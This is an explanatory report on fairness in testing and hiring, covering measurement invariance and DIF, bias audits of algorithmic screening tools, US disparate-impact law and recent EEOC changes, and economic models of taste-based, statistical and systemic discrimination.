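### Measurement invariance

A lack of measurement bias is the easiest of the four views to define exactly. Let θ stand for the construct, such as mathematical ability. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same θ have the same chance of each score R in every group:

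P(R = r | θ, A = a) = P(R = r | θ, A = b), or R ⊥ A | θ.

The groups' average scores may still differ, because the groups may differ in θ. The condition resembles separation, but separation compares people with the same recorded outcome Y, and nobody has a record of θ.

Psychologists often assume that scores follow a straight line:

R = τ + λθ + ε,

where τ is a starting level, λ is how steeply scores rise with ability, and ε is random error. Invariance then requires τ, λ and the spread of ε to be the same in every group. If τ is three points lower in group B, everyone in B loses three points. If λ is lower, the most able people in B lose the most. If ε varies more, scores in B are less reliable.

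### Differential item functioning

Test developers usually look for measurement bias one question at a time. A question, or item, shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A standard check is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands by total score, which stands in for ability. Within each band, the analyst compares the two groups' odds of success, meaning the number of people who answered correctly divided by the number who did not. The last step is to pool these comparisons into one odds ratio:

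α = Σ(s_A × f_B / N) / Σ(f_A × s_B / N).

In each band, s_A and f_A are the numbers of people from group A who succeeded and failed, s_B and f_B are the same for group B, and N is everyone in the band. The sums run over all bands. If α is 1, people from A and B with the same total did equally well on the question. If it is above 1, the question was harder for B.

Suppose 100 people from each group take a test. Group A's results are the same on two of its questions, but group B's differ.

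| Total score | Group A, correct on either question | Group B, correct on question 1 | Group B, correct on question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 20 | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Middle | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| High | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All | 59 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

On question 1, 59% of A and 41% of B succeed, but the groups do equally well within every band. In the low band, s_A × f_B is 4 × 40 and f_A × s_B is 16 × 10, and both equal 160. The products match in the other bands too, so α is 1 and the question is unbiased. The overall gap arises because more people from B have low totals. On question 2, people from B do worse in every band. The two sums are 12.4 and 5.1, so α is about 2.4, which means that the odds of success are about 2.4 times as high for someone from A as for someone from B with a similar total.

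A question can also be biased even when both groups have the same overall success rate. If the number of people from B who answered a third question correctly were 20, 21 and 18 in the three bands, both groups would have a success rate of 59%. But α would be about 0.4, because people from A would have done worse than people from B with similar totals.

If a question favours group A among low scorers and group B among high scorers, the differences can cancel out when pooled. Analysts look for this "nonuniform" DIF with other methods, such as a regression that lets the gap between groups vary with ability.

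Matching people on their total score is circular if most of the questions are biased. People who get 24 questions right on a 40-question test have an average success rate of 60% across the questions, whichever group they belong to, so the questions cannot all look harder for group B. If every question is equally biased against B, none will stand out. A single fair question among them would appear to favour B, because people from B who score 24 despite the bias are more able than people from A with the same score.

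Analysts can avoid this by matching people on "anchor" questions that are free of bias, but they need evidence from outside the test to know which questions those are. DIF analysis is therefore good at finding questions that are inconsistent with the rest of a test, but it cannot show that the test as a whole is fair.

### Causes of item bias

*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) discusses two maths questions that drew complaints. A question about basketball had the largest gap between the sexes on the 1987 SAT, with about 27% more males than females answering correctly. That figure does not establish differential item functioning (DIF), because it compares all males with all females rather than those of similar ability. The other question, from a 2019 New York algebra exam, required students to know how many wheels bicycles and tricycles have, which someone still learning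 English might not know.

Even a large DIF statistic shows only that an association between group and answer remains after matching. In *Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs*, Suk and Lyu proposed a causal definition of item bias, which separates two ways a student's group can affect their answer. English learners may have had worse maths teaching, which lowers their ability and so their chance of answering correctly. Or they may know the maths but not the word "tricycle", in which case the effect doesn't pass through ability. Only this second, direct effect counts as bias in the question. The effect through ability is "permissible" only in the sense that the question is measuring what it should. The poor teaching may still be an injustice, but rewriting the question would not correct it.

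Isolating the direct path from group membership to a student's answer requires asking how the student would have answered if they had the same ability but belonged to the other group. Many statisticians reject such questions because they think a cause must be something people could in principle change, and no experimenter can assign a student a different sex or race. Others, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accept hypothetical changes as long as the causal model is clear. They point out that the moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can alter it.

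Suk and Lyu now side with the first camp. They replace the group with a component of it that someone could change, such as experience of sport or knowledge of English words, and ask how answers would change with it. A test developer can then see what to fix and might, for example, state the number of wheels in the question. The developer must still argue that the component is irrelevant to the construct, as vocabulary is when a test measures algebra but not when it measures reading.

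### From test questions to algorithms

*A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Suk and Han, 2023) adapts DIF to check computer models. It replaces the answer to a question with the model's decision D, and ability with a "fair attribute" W, meaning information that may legitimately influence the decision. A model shows differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) if people with the same W have different chances of selection in different groups. Computer scientists already had a name for the absence of DAF, conditional statistical parity. The paper adds ready-made statistical tests and a distinction between disparities that are constant across W and disparities that vary with it.

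Suk and Han tried the method on data about 11,532 American pupils who started kindergarten in 1998. They trained a model on 60 features to predict which pupils would have to repeat the year, and it recommended holding back everyone whose predicted probability exceeded a threshold. The fair attribute combined six scores from tests of reading, maths and general knowledge. At every threshold from 0.25 to 0.50, the model violated independence by sex, race, ethnicity and poverty. Nearly all the checks comparing pupils with similar test scores detected DAF at thresholds up to 0.40, though two of the three methods detected no DAF by poverty. Above 0.40 the checks generally detected none, and Suk and Han concluded that a higher threshold would make the model free of DAF.

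That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Few pupils repeat kindergarten, and a higher threshold leaves fewer recommendations to compare, so the tests are more likely to miss a real disparity. The model was also trained on schools' decisions, and earlier research had found that schools disproportionately held back boys, ethnic minorities and poor children.

The method compares one pair of groups at a time. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024) extends it to groups defined by combinations of traits, such as race and sex. Testing many combinations can produce too many false alarms. For DIF analysis, *Beg to DIFfer* (An and Kim, 2025) proposes correcting this by using simulation to adjust the significance levels.

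### Automated essay scoring

A program that marks essays can treat a group unfairly in two ways. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) gives the example of non-native speakers. The program might consistently mark them down, which is bias, or it might mark some of them accurately and others arbitrarily, which is excess variance. An auditor who looked only at average errors would miss the excess variance.

FairTree, Debelak's adaptation of a method from testing research, searches for groups that a model treats differently. The auditor lists the characteristics to check but does not have to set the boundaries between groups in advance. For each essay, the algorithm calculates the marking program's error by subtracting the human marker's score from the program's. It then sorts the essays by a characteristic such as the writer's age and keeps a running total of how far each error is above or below the average.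 If the program is equally accurate at all ages, the total stays near zero. If it undermarks writers under 15, the total falls until that age and then rises back to zero, and FairTree splits the sample at 15. A second running total, of squared errors, detects changes in variance. FairTree then repeats the search within each part.

Debelak tested two versions of the FairTree algorithm on simulated scores from 1 to 4. In one set-up, 50 of 500 writers were non-native speakers, and the program's scores for them were off by half a point on average. The better version identified native language as the source in 93% of trials. Smaller effects were harder to find. With a difference of a quarter of a point, it detected a problem in 32% of trials when the affected group had 50 members and in 91% when it had 100. In another set-up, the program penalised one essay topic, and boys and girls tended to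 choose different topics. FairTree detected a problem in every trial but identified the topic as the source in only 66%, so an auditor could easily have blamed the problem on sex.

These trials show how well FairTree finds a bias of known size, but not how any working essay-scoring program treats real groups of students. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* defines bias as a difference in predicted scores between groups with the same true level of the construct. Someone auditing a working program has only human marks to stand in for that true level. If the markers penalise non-native speakers by half a point and the program copies them exactly, every error measured against their marks is zero, and FairTree will not detect the penalty.

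### Unbiased measurement and unbiased prediction

If groups differ in ability, a test with measurement invariance generally cannot also be unbiased in Cleary's sense, which requires the same score to predict the same performance in every group. Roger Millsap showed this in work published from 1997 onwards, as Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) report in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*.

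Random error is the reason. Suppose that ability averages 100 in group A and 90 in group B, that it is normally distributed with the same spread in both, and that the test measures it on the same scale with a reliability of 0.8. The best estimate of someone's ability then lies between their score and their group's average:

expected ability = 0.8 × score + 0.2 × group average.

For a score of 95, this gives 96 in group A and 94 in group B. The person from A was probably a little unlucky, and the person from B a little lucky. If performance depends on ability in the same way in both groups, people from B will perform slightly worse than people from A with the same score. A single regression line will then overpredict B's performance, and by Cleary's definition the test will be biased in B's favour, even though equally able people in the two groups have the same chance of getting each score.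 Borsboom and colleagues suggest that this effect may explain part of the overprediction found for minority students.

A developer could make one line fit both groups by adding questions that lower B's scores by 2.5 points at every level of ability. Borsboom and colleagues think this shows that Cleary's definition is wrong. They also object that under this definition, whether a test counts as biased depends on which outcome one predicts and when one measures it. Cleary's standard has a practical advantage, though, because colleges can observe grades but not ability.

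Measurement invariance does not guarantee equal error rates either. Suppose an applicant's chance of passing a screen depends only on how well qualified they are:

| Applicants | Chance of passing | Number in group A | Number in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the standard | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| Just above it | 60% | 20 | 20 |
| Just below it | 30% | 20 | 20 |
| Well below it | 10% | 20 | 50 |

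The screen passes 48 of the 60 qualified applicants from A, or 80%, but only 21 of the 30 from B, or 70%, because most qualified people in A are well above the standard, where mistakes are rare, while most in B are just above it. The false positive rate is 20% in A and 16% in B, and the positive predictive value is 86% in A and 66% in B. Borsboom and colleagues proved that this pattern always appears if ability is normally distributed with the same spread and a different average in each group.

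Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected part of that paper's result for groups with unequal spreads and extended the proof to many other distributions. They also compared the result with those of Kleinberg and Chouldechova. Under Kleinberg's and Chouldechova's results, a firm can equalise either error rates or predictive values, but a firm that insists on measurement invariance will generally be unable to equalise either.

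An auditor who finds true positive rates of 80% in group A and 70% in group B therefore cannot conclude that the screen measures ability less well in group B. The firm could equalise the rates by setting a lower cut score for B, but then equally able people from the two groups would have different chances of passing. Borsboom and colleagues doubt that anyone can give an unambiguous definition of fair test use.

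### Biased labels

Any bias in the target variable undermines these checks. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) divides algorithmic bias into parts that come from the choice of inputs, the choice of outcome and the training procedure. Any disparity that remains reflects one group's structural disadvantage. The division is exact, but it requires knowing each applicant's true productivity, and employers don't know it.

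Suppose 30 of 100 workers from group B perform well, but prejudiced supervisors give six of those 30 poor ratings. A model that predicted the ratings perfectly would satisfy both separation and sufficiency on the employer's records, but it would reject a fifth of B's good workers.

College grades can be biased labels too. Prejudiced marking is one cause, and Kizilcec and Lee point out that a lack of learning resources can also lower a group's grades. In Suk and Lyu's terms, prejudiced marking affects grades directly, while a lack of resources affects them through what students learn. Correcting for prejudiced marking would not remove the effect of missing resources, and one cannot tell from grades alone how much each contributes.

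Test developers can compare 40 questions with one another, but an employer often has only one rating for each worker and nothing to compare it with. Sales figures or a second supervisor's opinion would help, unless any prejudice in the rating affects them too.

### Language models as markers and test-takers

Language models now grade other models' work, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to this practice. A model's grades are unreliable if it grades the same answer differently each time, and they lack validity if its errors are systematic. Repeating the grading will not correct systematic errors.

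Researchers also give language models tests of personality and intelligence that psychologists designed for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to interpreting the results the way one would interpret a person's. In one sample, people's average scores on five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Such tests word some questions in the opposite direction and reverse their scores. If half the questions are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other. Its average of 3 is within the range of people's averages, even though its answers don't depend on the content of the questions.

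Sühr and colleagues recommend testing for measurement invariance between people and language models, for example by estimating λ for each question in both groups. If the values differ, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in language models, if they have it at all.

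## Adverse impact, job-relatedness and validity in hiring

Rejected applicants can rarely find out how well an employer's screen measures ability, but US employment law gives them a way to raise the question in court. If a screen selects one group at a much lower rate than another, the employer may have to show that the screen is related to the job.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

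Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, had confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require new employees in every other department to pass two aptitude tests. It also required a high-school diploma, held by 34% of white men in the state but only 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas were already doing the better-paid jobs well. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled for the Black employees. It held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that neither requirement was significantly related to performance.

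Later cases turned this ruling into a sequence of steps, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991:

1. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that would reduce the disparity.

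The plaintiff does not have to prove intent, but a disparity alone is not enough to win. The first step can be difficult when a model combines hundreds of features, but the statute lets a plaintiff challenge the whole selection process if its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, joined three other federal bodies in issuing the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the hiring example, the selection rates of 38% and 56% give a ratio of 0.68, so the screen fails the four-fifths rule.

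A perfect screen would have a lower ratio of 30/60, or 0.5. Independence would rule this screen out, but the legal test would only require the firm to defend it, which would be easy.

The ratio is unreliable in small samples. Suppose 10 people from each group apply and everyone has a 50% chance of passing. Luck alone brings the ratio below 0.8 about 56% of the time. With 100 applicants from each group, this still happens about one time in nine. A single decision can also change the result. If five people from A pass, the ratio is 0.8 when four people from B pass and 0.6 when three do.

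Large employers can have the opposite problem. If a firm passes 50% of 10,000 applicants from A and 42% of 10,000 from B, the ratio is 0.84, but a gap of 800 people is very unlikely to be due to chance. The guidelines therefore allow agencies to disregard a low ratio based on small numbers, and to act on a higher one if the gap is statistically and practically significant. In the hiring example, a gap of 18 percentage points or more would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

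An employer cannot defend a biased screening step by balancing the final results. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion, again a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who had failed the exam could still challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals as well as groups. Employers often use computer models only for the first cut, so an audit of final hires alone can miss this kind of harm.

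Computer scientists borrowed the ratio and often left out the other two steps. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman et al., 2015) defines a dataset as having disparate impact if the ratio is 0.8 or lower, and proposes altering the data to raise it. Watkins, McKenna and Chen objected to such borrowing in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022). Without the other two steps, the legal test becomes a loose version of independence, which a firm can satisfy with a screen unrelated to the job.

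In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because Black candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates and the city feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court agreed that the disparity was large enough to start a case. But it found no strong evidence that the city would have lost, since the exams were job-related and nobody had shown that an equally good alternative was available. The Court held that the city had itself violated Title VII by discarding the results because of race.

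### Evidence that a screen is job-related

The Uniform Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence for the second step. Criterion-related evidence shows that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance. Content evidence shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct evidence shows that the test measures a trait that matters for the job.

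Criterion-related evidence depends on a sound measure of job performance. The Supreme Court addressed biased or meaningless measures in 1975 in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, where the company had compared its employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Court rejected the study partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. It also objected that the company had studied experienced white workers, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. A model trained on a firm's current staff raises the same two problems.

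Meeting the guidelines takes a lot of work. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. An employer whose screen has no adverse impact does not have to conduct a study, so firms have an incentive to equalise selection rates and never find out whether the screen works.

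### The trade-off between validity and diversity

Personnel psychologists long believed that employers had to choose between predicting job performance well and reducing racial gaps in hiring. Tests of general cognitive ability seemed to be among the best predictors of performance, but they also produced some of the largest gaps between racial groups.

Race-norming was one way to avoid this problem. It ranks people within their own group, which removes the gap between groups and keeps the order within each group. If group B's average score is one standard deviation below group A's, an average scorer from B is at the 16th percentile of A but the 50th percentile of B. In 1991 Congress banned race-norming, along with any other adjustment of employment test scores, or use of different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban also rules out the most direct ways of applying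 Thorndike's and Cole's selection rules to such tests. If a model's score counts as an employment test, employers cannot use the separate thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed either.

Employers can still change which predictors they use and how much weight each one gets, as long as the weights are the same for everyone. Suppose a firm gives a cognitive test weight w and a structured interview weight 1 − w. (In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by a fixed scheme.) Let r_T and r_I be the correlations of test and interview with job performance, and ρ their correlation with each other. With both scores on a common scale, the combined score's correlation with performance is

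validity = [w × r_T + (1 − w) × r_I] / √[w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ].

Replacing the two correlations with the two gaps between groups, in standard deviations, gives the gap in the combined score. *Combining Predictors to Achieve Optimal Trade-Offs Between Selection Quality and Adverse Impact* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2007) presents a method for searching the possible weights for those that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither selection quality nor adverse impact can be improved without making the other worse.

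The results depend heavily on how well each method predicts performance. A widely used 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gave both cognitive tests and structured interviews a validity of 0.51. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered these figures to 0.31 for cognitive tests and 0.42 for structured interviews, mainly because they disagreed with a statistical correction.

The correction is for "range restriction". A firm can measure performance only among the people it hires. If it hires only high scorers, its workers' scores vary less than its applicants' did, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance. Researchers estimate the correlation among all applicants with the formula

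corrected r = U × r / √[1 + (U² − 1) × r²],

where U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of workers' scores. If U is 1.5, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36. But in many studies researchers gave the test to existing workers whom the firm had hired by other means, so their scores should vary nearly as much as applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had applied large corrections to these studies without good reason.

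The table compares the two sets of estimates. It assumes that the groups differ by 1 standard deviation on the test and 0.25 on the interview, that the two scores correlate at 0.2, and that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. The firm selects half of group A and applies the same cutoff to group B.

| Weight on the test | Ratio of selection rates | Validity, 1998 estimates | Validity, 2022 estimates |
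|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

With the 1998 estimates, the firm's most valid option is to weight the two equally. Dropping the test would raise the ratio from 0.42 to 0.80 but reduce validity by almost a quarter. With the 2022 estimates, the most valid option in the table is a 40% weight on the test, and dropping the test from that combination would reduce validity by only about an eighth. A 50% weight is no longer worth considering, because a 40% weight gives higher validity and a higher ratio.

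Berry and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of analysis with the revised figures for six selection methods. They found that leaving out cognitive tests generally had little or no effect on validity and substantially reduced adverse impact. Reaching a ratio of 0.8 still meant giving up some validity, though less than psychologists had thought.

The revision is disputed. Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that range restriction can be considerable even among existing workers, for example because the methods used to hire them also favoured people with high cognitive ability. If they are right, the true figure for cognitive tests is above 0.31. In 2024, however, Sackett and colleagues reviewed 113 studies from this century and estimated it at 0.22. All these figures rely mostly on supervisors' ratings of performance, which may be biased.

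### What vendors audit

Many employers buy their screening tools from specialist vendors. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) examined the public statements of 18 vendors that assessed applicants with questionnaires, video interviews or games. Most mentioned bias, but fewer than half explicitly discussed adverse impact or legal compliance. Some described similar procedures for removing bias. They trained a model on data about a client's employees, checked its selection rates against the four-fifths rule, removed features that contributed to a disparity, and retrained it.

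This procedure avoids race-norming because the finished model treats everyone's data the same way. It also amounts to choosing a row in a table like the one above. But if a vendor publishes only the ratio, its clients cannot tell how much validity they gave up, or whether the model had any to begin with.

Outside auditors have had the same narrow focus. In 2021, Wilson and colleagues published an audit of pymetrics, a vendor that assessed applicants with computer games. Pymetrics funded the audit and gave them access to its code. They confirmed that the company tested its models against the four-fifths rule, as it claimed, but they did not test whether the games predicted job performance.

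Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, complains that vendors advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of validity. One of the tasks he describes measures how long applicants wait before popping a virtual balloon. Journalists found that Retorio, a tool that analyses videos of applicants, scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Rhea and colleagues (2022) found that a tool for inferring personality from résumés often scored the same résumé differently as a PDF than as plain text. A tool that unreliable cannot validly measure anything stable about the applicant.

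These tests covered only a few products, and a lack of independent evidence does not prove that the others fail. The products should also be compared with the methods employers would otherwise use. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of unstructured interviews at only 0.19, and Narayanan suspects that employers tolerate unproven tools partly because their older methods work poorly too.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to notify applicants. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates. It also doesn't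 require evidence that the tool is valid, so a tool that picked applicants at random would do well in the audit.

Few employers have published audit reports. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether they rely on a tool heavily enough for the law to apply. Violations carry fines of up to $1,500 a day (Mills 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has done little to find violators. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

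### The federal government's retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC has since decided to stop disparate-impact investigations.

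In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the agency's guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argued that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will choose people by race to even out the numbers, as New Haven did. In its view, disparate-impact law may be used only to detect probable intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would be equally effective and no more costly.

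This reading would greatly weaken the second step. The office lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job-related, yet the Supreme Court struck down requirements of these kinds in *Griggs*. The office explains this by saying that Duke Power's history created a serious risk that the discrimination was intentional, although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

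The third step would become harder too. With the 2022 estimates in the table, cutting the test's weight from 40% to 20% raises the ratio from 0.48 to 0.64 and lowers validity from 0.48 to 0.46. An employer could refuse the change because the alternative is slightly less effective. An employer that makes the change voluntarily could also be at risk, because the office regards even a race-neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The same reasoning could apply to vendors who remove features from a model to raise its ratio.

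Many vendors adjust selection rates and offer little proof of validity, which gives some support to the office's argument about incentives. But this is also a reason to demand better evidence of validity, and the office's position would make such evidence less necessary. In a reply summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the office misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute. The office's opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases.

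The EEOC is also withdrawing its own rules. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. That month it also sent its proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's published timetable projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that withdrawal would leave Title VII unchanged. Employers would still have to justify a screen with adverse impact, but would lose the official method for doing so. Courts might still apply the guidelines' principles.

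A separate proposal would end employers' duty to keep the records needed to compare selection rates by race, ethnicity and sex. *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (Seyfarth, 2026) notes that these record-keeping rules are part of employers' legal basis for collecting such data. Without the data, neither an employer nor a plaintiff could calculate a four-fifths ratio. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (Hsu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the commission also voted 2–1 to end the requirement, in place since 1966, that companies report their workers' race and sex.

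Private plaintiffs and the states can still act. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The most important private case is *Mobley v. Workday*, against a company whose software many employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a further ruling in June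 2026 allowed claims under California law to proceed.

The Justice Department's opinion expressly excludes age discrimination, so it does not cover the age claim. In 2005 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims about age, but employers can defend against them more easily, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's arguments that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective. These arguments bear on the first step, in which the plaintiffs must connect a disparity to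 a particular practice. If each employer set up the software differently, there may be no single selection rate to compare. The court has scheduled a hearing on the age collective for 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

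## Economic and sociological concepts of discrimination

Plaintiffs in a case like the one against Workday have to trace a disparity to a particular practice. Economists and sociologists ask more broadly why employers treat groups differently and how much of a gap exists before an employer opens an application.

### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker described discrimination as a taste. A prejudiced employer acts as though hiring someone from group B carried an extra cost, d. If the wage is $50,000 and d is $5,000, the employer will hire anyone from group A who brings in more than $50,000, but only those from group B who bring in more than $55,000. The employer forgoes profit by turning away workers from group B who would bring in between $50,000 and $55,000, so Becker expected competition to put pressure on prejudiced firms.

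Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) showed that employers without any such dislike may also discriminate. An employer who cannot observe productivity may use group membership to estimate it. Economists call this statistical discrimination. In the earlier example of random error in a test, the best estimate of ability for someone who scores 95 was 96 in group A and 94 in group B. An employer who pays people according to these estimates will pay the applicant from A more than the applicant from B, despite their equal scores. Arrow added that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If employers expect little from people in B whatever their training, fewer people in B will find training worthwhile.

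Replacing a prejudiced manager with a model that ranks applicants by predicted performance removes the manager's taste for discrimination from that decision, unless the model is trained to predict the same manager's ratings. Greater accuracy does not remove statistical discrimination. If the data include group membership, or postcodes that reveal it, the most accurate model will estimate 96 for one applicant and 94 for the other. A model that gave both the same estimate would violate calibration within groups.

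### Systemic discrimination

Sociologists and legal scholars have long argued that discrimination in one institution affects people's chances in others. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) made this idea measurable for economists. Direct discrimination means treating people from different groups differently when their records are the same. Systemic discrimination arises when discrimination elsewhere has given equally qualified people different records. Total discrimination combines the two.

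Let S be an applicant's record and q their qualification at some chosen starting point. Let f_a and f_b be the rules by which an employer turns a record into a decision for each group. Then, for people with qualification q,

total = E[f_a(S) | q, a] − E[f_b(S) | q, b],

direct = E[f_a(S) − f_b(S) | q, a],

systemic = E[f_b(S) | q, a] − E[f_b(S) | q, b],

where E is an average over the people described after the bar. The direct and systemic parts add up to the total. The systemic part applies one rule to both groups, so any gap that remains must come from their records.

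Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 job-seekers with the same mix of skills. A recruitment agency rates everyone's skill correctly but then adds a point for people in A. A bank and a retailer see only the ratings. The bank interviews everyone with a rating of at least 8, and the retailer everyone with at least 7.

| True skill | People in each group | Rating in A | Rating in B | Bank interviews | Retailer interviews |
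|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 9 | 8 | Both groups | Both groups |
| 7 | 40 | 8 | 7 | A only | Both groups |
| 6 | 30 | 7 | 6 | Neither group | A only |
| Total interviews | | | | 70 from A, 30 from B | 100 from A, 70 from B |

Neither employer discriminates directly, because both treat people with the same rating alike. All the discrimination in their decisions is systemic.

The agency's bias comes from an example in the 2022 version of Bohren, Hull and Imas's paper, which also considers an employer who knows the ratings are inflated. If the bank subtracted a point from every rating in A, it would interview 30 people from each group. It would then discriminate directly against A, by just enough to cancel the systemic discrimination against B. A researcher who compared people with the same rating would find only the bias against A.

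An accurate model that ignores group membership does not solve the problem. Suppose the bank trained a model to predict true skill from the rating alone. The people with a rating of 8 include 40 from A with a skill of 7 and 30 from B with a skill of 8, so the model would predict about 7.4 for all of them and underrate those from B. The model could correct this only by using group membership.

In this example, the earlier bias affects only the information about applicants. In other cases, bias can also affect their productivity, as when people who are refused a first job never learn the work. Even a perfect prediction of performance would then pass on the effects of the earlier refusal.

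How much discrimination a researcher finds therefore depends on the starting point. Bohren and colleagues' 2024 draft illustrates this with an invented example in which doctors recommend cancer screening. One economist gives doctors identical files for Black and white patients and finds a slight bias against white patients. Another lets nurses write the files and finds a slight bias against Black patients, because the nurses use more serious language about white patients' family histories. A third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a much larger gap, because Black patients are less likely to know their family history. All three measure correctly but disagree about which earlier disadvantages to count.

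### Correspondence experiments

The standard way to measure direct discrimination is the correspondence experiment. A researcher sends employers fictitious applications and compares the callback rates for each kind of name. Because the researcher assigns the names at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain a consistent gap.

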